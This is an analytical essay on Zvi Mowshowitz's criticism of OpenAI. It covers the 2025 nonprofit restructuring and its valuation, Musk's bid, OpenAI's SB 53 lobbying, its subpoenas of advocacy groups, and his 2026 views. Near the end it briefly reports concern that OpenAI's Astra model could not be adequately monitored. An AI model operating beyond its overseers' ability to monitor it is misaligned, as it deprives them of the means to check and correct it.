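If the only possible outcomes are $0.5 trillion and $10 trillion, the cap is worth more on average as long as the chance of the larger one is above about 2%, so someone who takes OpenAI's ambitions even slightly seriously would keep it. The result also depends heavily on C, which outsiders did not know. With Levine's hypothetical $272 billion, the break-even point falls to about $370 billion, less than investors thought OpenAI was worth by October 2025. New investment since 2024 would raise the break-even point again.

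The model leaves out control and the long wait for profits above the cap. It also counts every dollar equally, although a charity's first $100 billion probably does more good than its tenth. Most importantly, it holds V constant across both arrangements. If OpenAI can grow much larger without the caps, 26% of the larger company could be worth more than the old claim on the smaller one.

### Musk's bid and the retreat on control

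On 10 February 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake in the business, as 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* recounted. By Mowshowitz's account, Altman had been planning to buy out the nonprofit for about $40 billion, although the for-profit arm's valuation had risen to $260 billion. Mowshowitz was already calling Altman's plan potentially the largest theft in human history. He did not believe Musk's promise to return OpenAI to open models, and thought releasing them would endanger national security. He thought Musk had designed the offer to be rejected, so that OpenAI would have to pay the nonprofit closer to what its stake was worth.

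Musk's $97.4 billion offer was designed to be rejected, so it is poor evidence of value. Still, it made $40 billion harder to defend, because directors who refused Musk would have to explain why they had accepted less than half as much from insiders. They could answer that a charity with a safety mission need not sell to the highest bidder, but that is also a reason not to sell control to anyone.

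Other opponents cared more about control than price. In April the twelve former employees who asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that the company had used it to recruit staff. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring, quoted Altman saying in 2020 that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". A higher price would have partly addressed Altman's concern, but not the former employees' objection.

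On 5 May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control and make it a large shareholder. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation and lose its profit caps. In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, Mowshowitz warned that the fight was "far from over" and found it suspicious that OpenAI had not said how large the stake would be. The concession should also have lowered his estimate of what the nonprofit was owed. The nonprofit was no longer selling control, or at least not all of it, so OpenAI mainly owed it compensation for the profits above the caps.

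One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that he should respond more warmly when OpenAI improves. Another partly agreed, but objected that it is very hard to predict how praise or blame will affect a company, and that choosing one's words for their effect is "gross". The second reader still thought it worth quoting the blog Astral Codex Ten, which praised Altman for foreseeing that he would be tempted to turn the charity into an ordinary company, and for having "tied himself to the mast" by designing a structure that could stop him. The praise was backhanded, since Altman was by then trying to escape that structure.

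The first reader's advice makes sense if OpenAI cares what Mowshowitz thinks. But his readers also use his posts to judge how much has changed, and praise meant as an incentive would be less useful to them. In October, he said that the terms on control were better than he had expected.

### The final terms

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that the nonprofit would receive at least $100 billion in equity (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake*, 2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October.

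| | Before | Plan reported in autumn 2024 | Final terms, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit | Not the nonprofit | The nonprofit, through the right to choose directors |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Nearly all profit above the caps | At least 25% of the shares | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |

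The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a 26% stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Altman reportedly took no equity.

The warrant is a right to receive more shares later. OpenAI said the Foundation would get "significant additional equity" if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, but did not say how much. Starting from a valuation of $500 billion, and ignoring new shares, a tenfold rise means a company worth about $5 trillion. In the example above, the nonprofit does better under the old cap once the company is worth more than $1.35 trillion. Between those two valuations, the nonprofit would be worse off than under the old cap and would get nothing from the warrant.

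The conditions on control and safety appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
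- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions, including a halt to a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. Within a year, at least one other director must do the same.
- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of its special voting shares.

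In his response, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with these provisions. He thought that if they lasted and the nonprofit used them wisely, they would matter more than its share of the profits.

He doubted that they would last. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards, and he considered the nonprofit's board "essentially captured by Altman". The nonprofit's control depends on special shares that its board can choose to give up. He also regretted that the nonprofit had not kept the power to appoint or dismiss the chief executive directly. That loss matters because the 2023 board used that power, and its successor would have to work through the company's directors. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, pointed out another weakness: OpenAI could classify most business decisions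 as unrelated to safety or security.

### Was it theft?

Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, said there was a plausible case for more than $500 billion, and left the full calculation to others. He also quoted an estimate that implied OpenAI was worth $30.9 trillion. He called that calculation "deeply silly", but still held that most of the money OpenAI might make would come in scenarios where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

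Mowshowitz's figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the time. If the nonprofit received $130 billion and lost another $250 billion, it must have been entitled to $380 billion, or 76% of the company. A loss of $500 billion would mean it was entitled to more than the entire company. By his earlier standard, that the nonprofit should get just over half the shares, it received about $120 billion too little.

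The lower estimate, a loss of $250 billion, does follow from a 51% entitlement if OpenAI is valued at $1 trillion, the valuation at which it was reportedly hoping to go public. Mowshowitz had at first believed the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share. He corrected the mistake and apologised, but did not change his estimates of the loss.

He also suspected that Microsoft had received extra shares at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI said that Microsoft would have held 32.5% without the recent funding rounds. Mowshowitz thought this figure left out the nonprofit's stake, in which case Microsoft should have ended up with about 24% rather than the 27% it received. But if the 32.5% already accounted for the nonprofit, new investors alone could explain the drop to 27%. OpenAI's wording fits that reading at least as well.

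The case for OpenAI starts with its need for capital. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), addressed to California's attorney general, defended the restructuring plan against a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, and explained that investors had made their money conditional on it. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) put the funding at stake in the tens of billions of dollars. The round led by SoftBank required OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

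Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI could have offered new investors uncapped shares without removing the caps on old ones. He also found it absurd that people who had invested at a valuation below $200 billion would demand refunds from a company now worth $500 billion. Levine had argued in 2024 that OpenAI could become an ordinary for-profit company without scrapping the old formula, but that keeping it would make new shares hard to price and therefore hard to sell.

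That difficulty justifies buying out the old claims, but not at a low price. But Mowshowitz's point about refunds is weaker than it looks, because the $500 billion valuation probably assumed that the restructuring would go through. Several readers made this objection, including one who commented under his post that if OpenAI could not become a normal company, the nonprofit's old rights would be worth less than the 26%.

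*OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, a guest post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explained that a buyout at the right price could leave both sides better off if ordinary shares are worth more to investors than distant, uncertain profits are to a charity. The Foundation can also start spending now. It committed an initial $25 billion to health research and to helping society withstand the risks of AI, whereas under the cap it might have waited decades and received nothing. Another argument on Astral Codex Ten was that if regulators had blocked the restructuring, OpenAI's staff could have left and the charity would have owned an empty company. This was plausible, since nearly all of them had threatened to leave in November 2023. But a commenter there warned that if the restructuring succeeded, other founders might set up "stealth for-profits", collecting donations and tax breaks as charities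 until it suited them to convert.

These arguments make a strong case that some deal was better for the nonprofit than none, but they don't show whether 26% was a fair share of the gain. That depended on who was bargaining for the nonprofit. Its board approved the deal unanimously, but almost the same people would run the company that benefited. Chan Loui had told Transformer in 2024 that the directors were commonly thought to be friendly to Altman, and that those who had tried to protect the nonprofit's purpose had left.

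The attorneys general were therefore the main independent check, and their approval is evidence against Mowshowitz's position, though Delaware's is stronger evidence than California's. The Delaware Department of Justice reviewed the plan for a year, hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among its aims. California's attorney general agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's own representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view". Neither state's document gives a figure for what the nonprofit's old rights were worth.

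Mowshowitz's complaint is closer in law to a breach of duty, in which directors give up a charity's property for less than fair value. "Theft" is the wrong word because the nonprofit's board consented and the officials responsible for protecting its assets did not object. He has good grounds for saying that the nonprofit gave up a potentially very valuable claim, and that people with divided loyalties agreed to the price. But he has not shown that the price was unfair, let alone by $250 billion. To show that, he would need to know the investors' actual caps and the size of the warrant, and to defend a view of how likely OpenAI is to earn trillions.

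In October 2025 Mowshowitz thought Musk's lawsuit was the last major obstacle to the restructuring. The case went to trial in 2026, and Musk lost because he had filed too late. That result did not settle whether OpenAI paid the nonprofit a fair price in 2025 for its profits above the cap. A win for Musk might not have settled it either, since his central complaint was that Altman and OpenAI had broken the promises on which he gave them money in the early years.

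## Was OpenAI's lobbying in bad faith? Regulation, SB 53 and the subpoenas of 2025

While the restructuring was under dispute, Mowshowitz also followed OpenAI's dealings with governments, and by September 2025 he was accusing it of lobbying in bad faith. A company lobbies in bad faith when it makes arguments or demands it doesn't believe in, to mislead or intimidate people. That is a more serious charge than lobbying out of self-interest, which most people expect of companies.

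Mowshowitz had been more generous to Altman in the spring. In April 2025 Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed Altman on stage, and Mowshowitz called the interview "very good" on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Some of that praise was for Anderson's questions, but Mowshowitz also gave Altman some credit in *OpenAI #13*. He agreed that Altman was not in it for the money and appreciated that Altman was explicit about having changed his position, though he doubted the reason Altman gave.

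In the same post, Mowshowitz discussed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was cutting corners on safety testing. He thought the company's early record on releasing models had been "amazingly great", and recalled that it used to spend many months preparing a release. Now testers had days, and the version they tested was not always the one OpenAI released. He thought good people worked on these problems at OpenAI but that nobody could do the job under those conditions.

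Anderson had also raised Elon Musk's claim that power had corrupted Altman, and Altman asked for examples. Mowshowitz offered eight. Several concerned the board fight and the nonprofit, but he also complained that Altman now talked as if AI posed no risk of extinction, and that Altman had pledged to support regulation before OpenAI lobbied against it. One reader noticed that the list left out the exit agreements, and thought they revealed more about Altman's character than anything on it because they targeted OpenAI's own employees. The omission is odd, since the agreements had done so much to turn Mowshowitz against the company.

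### Altman returns to the Senate

In May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate again. Two years earlier he had proposed licences for powerful models. This time he said that requiring approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set standards for AI, he replied: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

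In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz quoted two differing accounts of the "disastrous" remark. According to a news summary, Altman was rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release, but according to Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, he was rejecting government approval. Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its systems at all. That question is fair only if the news summary is right. If Wildeford is right, Altman was turning against something close to his own 2023 proposal. That would be a bigger reversal, but many people sincerely oppose government approval of AI models.

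Altman told Senator Brian Schatz that some policy was good, but that experience had made him "more afraid that it could go too far". Mowshowitz thought the hearing completed Altman's "pivot to jingoism and opposing all meaningful regulation". To explain the pivot, he quoted Wildeford's main guess that Altman was trying to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes", which had changed a great deal since 2023.

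Wildeford's guess is a milder charge than bad faith, because a chief executive who stresses whatever suits his company and his audience may still believe what he says. But if the guess is right, Mowshowitz may have been wrong to judge in 2023 that Altman was not mainly saying what was good for OpenAI. Washington favoured regulation at the time, so Altman may have been matching the political mood on both occasions.

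### A $100 million fund and a letter to the governor

Mowshowitz's tone hardened in September. In *OpenAI #14*, he accused OpenAI of helping to run a political fund against AI regulation, sending California's governor a bad-faith letter, and attacking nonprofits that criticised it.

The fund, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It had $100 million, with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Mowshowitz said its purpose was to stop states from regulating AI "in any way for any reason". He had reason to link the fund to OpenAI and not just to Brockman, because the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was partly the idea of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. A month later Mowshowitz called Lehane its "architect", which went further than the *Journal*'s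 report.

The fund is good evidence that people at the top of OpenAI wanted to defeat state regulation, but not that they acted in bad faith, because a donor who openly spends money to get a result presumably wants it.

The letter is a better test because OpenAI's arguments in it can be checked. Lehane wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about SB 53, a bill that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. Legislators had already softened the bill by dropping a requirement that, starting in 2030, outside parties verify companies' safety claims.

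Lehane asked California to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they sign a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or "enter into a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". The Code of Practice sets out how AI companies can comply with EU law.

The request assumes that either the European code or a federal agreement would do roughly what SB 53 does. That is arguable for the European code. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who annotated the letter, called European regulation "imperfect but real". But he also said that the code's transparency section mostly has companies inform regulators and customers, and only encourages them to publish. SB 53 requires them to publish. The assumption is close to false for the federal agreement, because a company could agree to let an agency run a few tests on its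 models without having to publish anything or report any incidents. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the letter of why either step would achieve the bill's purpose.

OpenAI also stood to gain more from the proposal than the wording suggests. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said OpenAI was among the first to sign the European code and one of the few companies that tested models with the federal agency. So under its own proposal, OpenAI would probably have complied with SB 53 from the first day without doing anything new.

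The letter's argument that the bill would burden small developers was misleading. Mowshowitz replied that the bill covered only companies that spent $500 million on computing power for training. One of his readers checked the text and correctly found that the figure refers to annual revenue. OpenAI's argument still fails, because a company with that much revenue isn't small either.

Brundage gave the best reason to doubt that OpenAI believed what it wrote. OpenAI said it wanted federal leadership, but by his account it had never set out coherent principles for a federal law. He suspected that its real aim was simply fewer bills. But he also thought that whoever wrote the letter did not know what was in the code or in SB 53, so the writer may have sincerely believed an argument that was wrong.

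It was also possible to oppose the bill in good faith. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that any state law could make a catastrophe less likely, and thought all such laws would do the usual damage of needless regulation. OpenAI could have openly argued something like this, but instead it asked for an exemption and described it as a way to make California a leader in AI policy. The letter was misleading, and its argument about small developers is hard to explain as an honest mistake by a company that had studied the bill. But Mowshowitz wrote as if OpenAI's bad faith were obvious, when the evidence of what the company believed is indirect.

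Kwon later insisted that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. That may be true in the narrow sense that the company did not ask for a veto, but most people would say that a company opposes a bill if it asks to be exempted.

### Paranoia or pretence?

Mowshowitz's third charge drew on reporting by Emily Shugerman in the *San Francisco Standard*. She reported that OpenAI had come to suspect its nonprofit critics of working for Musk or other billionaires with stakes in its rivals. The suspicion was not new. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* counted nearly twenty mentions of Musk in OpenAI's reply to a coalition that opposed the restructuring.

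OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. Musk was suing it and had tried to buy it. Two wealthy donors whom OpenAI was watching, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. But the groups were unlikely to be working for Musk. Encode, a small advocacy group that supported SB 53, had complained to federal regulators about fake nude images made with AI from Musk's company xAI. Another group, LASST, had criticised xAI for giving up its status as a public benefit corporation. Both said they had never taken money from Musk. Mowshowitz argued that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic because he worried about AI, and that most of the rules Moskovitz funded campaigns for would hurt Anthropic's business.

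The title of "OpenAI #14" accuses the company of both paranoia and bad faith. The two charges conflict when applied to the idea that Musk was behind OpenAI's critics, because if the company's leaders really believed it, they were wrong but sincere. Mowshowitz addressed this in the post. He first suggested that the leaders knew better and were "simply lying". Then he allowed that a fight with Musk, on top of everything else OpenAI was attempting, could make anyone paranoid, and called that "highly understandable and sympathetic". He ended by hoping that they were lying, because he found the alternatives worse.

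One of his reasons for suspecting a lie was mistaken. He wrote that Lehane no more believed in a vast conspiracy of effective altruists than he had believed in the "vast right-wing conspiracy", a phrase Lehane had supposedly coined to dismiss the allegations about Bill Clinton and Monica Lewinsky. Shugerman had also credited Lehane with the phrase. A LessWrong reader checked and found that the first person known to have used it about the Clintons' critics was Hillary Clinton, in a 1998 interview. Lehane's memo on the subject, which dates from July 1995, before the affair began, accused the right of spreading conspiracy theories rather than of being a conspiracy, and does not contain the phrase.

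The reader granted that the memo also included some true stories, such as Gennifer Flowers's account of an affair with Clinton. Lehane still has a reputation for rough tactics, and someone who had worked with him on a campaign told the *New Yorker* that "the goal was intimidation". But the Lewinsky story, which Mowshowitz repeated a month later, is not evidence that Lehane invents conspiracies he doesn't believe in.

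### The subpoenas

After Newsom signed SB 53, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that while the bill was still under debate, a sheriff's deputy had come to his door with a subpoena from OpenAI, a legal demand for documents. He and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode had three full-time employees. Calvin called that period the most stressful of his professional life.

OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its court battle with Musk. Encode was not a party to that case, but it had filed an amicus brief, a document in which an outsider advises the court, supporting some of Musk's arguments against the restructuring. When the story first came out, the demands seemed to concern only links to Musk and to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Kwon then published the full list of nine, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, went through one by one:

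| Request | What OpenAI demanded | Whose involvement it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 8 | Documents on Encode's founding, gifts to Encode, and an open letter to OpenAI | Musk and his affiliates |
| 2, 3 | Coordination and communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | Anyone |
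| 6 | All documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it | Anyone |
| 7 | All documents about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI | Anyone, including Musk |
| 9 | All documents about Musk's bid of February 2025 or any other bid for OpenAI | Anyone |

Mowshowitz did not object to the request about Musk's donations and saw the point of some others, but he called the seventh request the "smoking gun". Calvin said complying with it would have meant handing over private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. SB 53 protected whistleblowers, so some of those people may have had good reason to keep their names from OpenAI.

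At least three other groups received subpoenas: LASST, the campaign group Eko, and the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, also received one personally at his home in Oklahoma. OpenAI asked Johnston for all his organisation's funding sources and for every document on OpenAI's governance. He said that in practice this meant a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. He said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had asked only whether Musk was paying him.

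Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, pointed out that none of these three groups had filed a brief in Musk's case. All three had campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon said that the subpoena to Johnston did not mention SB 53. Opposition to the restructuring explains OpenAI's choice of targets better than support for the bill does, although Mowshowitz's title calls them "Advocates of SB 53".

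### OpenAI's defence

In his first post, Kwon said that Encode, which had not fully disclosed its funding, had quickly sided with Musk, and that this raised "legitimate questions" about whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine way to find out. After people pointed to the request for everything on SB 53, he replied that "all" was standard language that lawyers on each side then negotiate down. He also disputed the impression that Calvin had been ambushed at dinner, saying that the law firm had used its usual vendor and that he understood someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

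OpenAI also said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. That hardly explains why OpenAI demanded copies of the groups' documents, since it could have just asked the groups to keep them.

Page answered most of this. He wrote that nonprofits often file amicus briefs and that it is highly unusual to subpoena them for it. Encode's brief had already included information about its funding. But he conceded that OpenAI had some legal basis, since it had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassing it and was entitled to relevant information from third parties if its requests were narrow and well founded. He thought they were neither, and that OpenAI was either fishing for information or trying to intimidate its critics. Page had worked with several of the groups, so he was not neutral.

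One of Mowshowitz's readers, a lawyer who had just answered a similarly overbroad subpoena, thought a fishing expedition was much more likely than intimidation. The reader said lawyers routinely ask for far too much, the other side refuses, and everyone moves on. The reader would have suspected intimidation if OpenAI had fought the refusals in court. Calvin's account fits this explanation, since he says Encode objected to the requests and OpenAI never replied. The reader was less forgiving about the visit to Calvin's home, if OpenAI was pursuing him personally and not as Encode's representative.

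Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He too thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he wasn't sure that was any better.

Mowshowitz accepted that lawyers escalate when nobody is watching. But he argued that OpenAI had no excuse for not watching by 2025, because it had already learned from the exit agreements what its lawyers might do in its name. He also noted that Kwon defended what the lawyers did instead of saying they had gone too far.

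Both replies show that OpenAI is responsible for the subpoenas, but not that it set out to frighten anyone. An executive in the middle of a lawsuit has reasons to defend his lawyers in public even if he privately regrets what they did. The breadth of the demands and the decision to send them to groups with no part in Musk's case are stronger evidence of intent, but a company convinced that Musk was secretly running its opposition might have done both anyway. Overzealous lawyers working for suspicious clients explain the public evidence at least as well as a plan to intimidate does, though the effect on a group with three employees and a lawyer to pay was much the same either way.

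### Dissent and the missing apology

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that what Calvin described "doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He took no position on SB 53, but he worried that OpenAI might become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" through many small choices that nobody challenged. Mowshowitz said that everyone owed Achiam a debt of gratitude. A few months later OpenAI disbanded Achiam's seven-person team and made him its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, though no public evidence connects that decision to his dissent.

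Another reader thought OpenAI's safety staff and its critics had more in common than either side admitted, and Achiam is a good example. The reader compared them to Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, who hated each other over particular disputes while sharing a philosophy that most of the world rejected. Mowshowitz had quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes saying that AI safety people almost universally hate OpenAI "with a passion", but Mowshowitz had also said this went too far. He still thought Altman understood the dangers better than most people and ran OpenAI more responsibly than most plausible replacements would. So the reader's objection applies more to Byrnes than to Mowshowitz. It also has little bearing on the lobbying, which was the work of Lehane's policy staff and outside lawyers.

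Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI could still admit that its lawyers had overstepped, apologise, and take steps to prevent a repeat. If that happened soon and came from Altman, Mowshowitz would be "something like 50% less concerned about this incident", even if Lehane kept his job. A reader asked why, arguing that Altman apologised after every scandal, nothing changed inside the company, and another scandal followed a few months later. Someone else guessed that Mowshowitz would rather deal with a man who knows what proper behaviour is, even if he doesn't always follow it, than with one who neither knows nor cares.

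The first reader had a point, because when OpenAI apologised for the exit agreements, it also released people from them, and the release mattered more than the apology. By October 2025 evidence-gathering in Musk's case had closed, so there was little left to undo, and Altman could only have offered words and a promise. Still, he would have had to contradict Kwon in public, and OpenAI's lawyers would have learned something about what he would tolerate.

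There had been no apology when Mowshowitz published the post. In *OpenAI #16*, in April 2026, he listed the subpoenas among the ways OpenAI had worked against regulation while Altman publicly called for it, and he again mentioned no apology.

### His view in 2026

"OpenAI #16" was largely a response to a long *New Yorker* profile that asked whether Altman could be trusted. Mowshowitz thought the answer was "very obviously" no. He still believed that Altman had been "more candid for longer than was efficient for the business" about the dangers of AI. But he now allowed that Altman might have been following his incentives all along, because OpenAI had needed to recruit and keep people who wanted to work somewhere noble.

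He continued to praise other people at the company. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed "an excellent warning" from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had written that nobody was prepared for AI that improves itself and that OpenAI would hold off on building larger systems if necessary. In the same post, he called the situation with OpenAI's Astra model "alarming" because people could not adequately monitor the model.

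*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his newsletter of 3 December, is similarly mixed. He called an OpenAI post on keeping people in control of the future "excellent", and noted that the company had agreed to "at least some form of embedded evaluators", meaning outside testers who work inside the company. He judged its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful, and he was still doing most of his own work with Anthropic's Claude.
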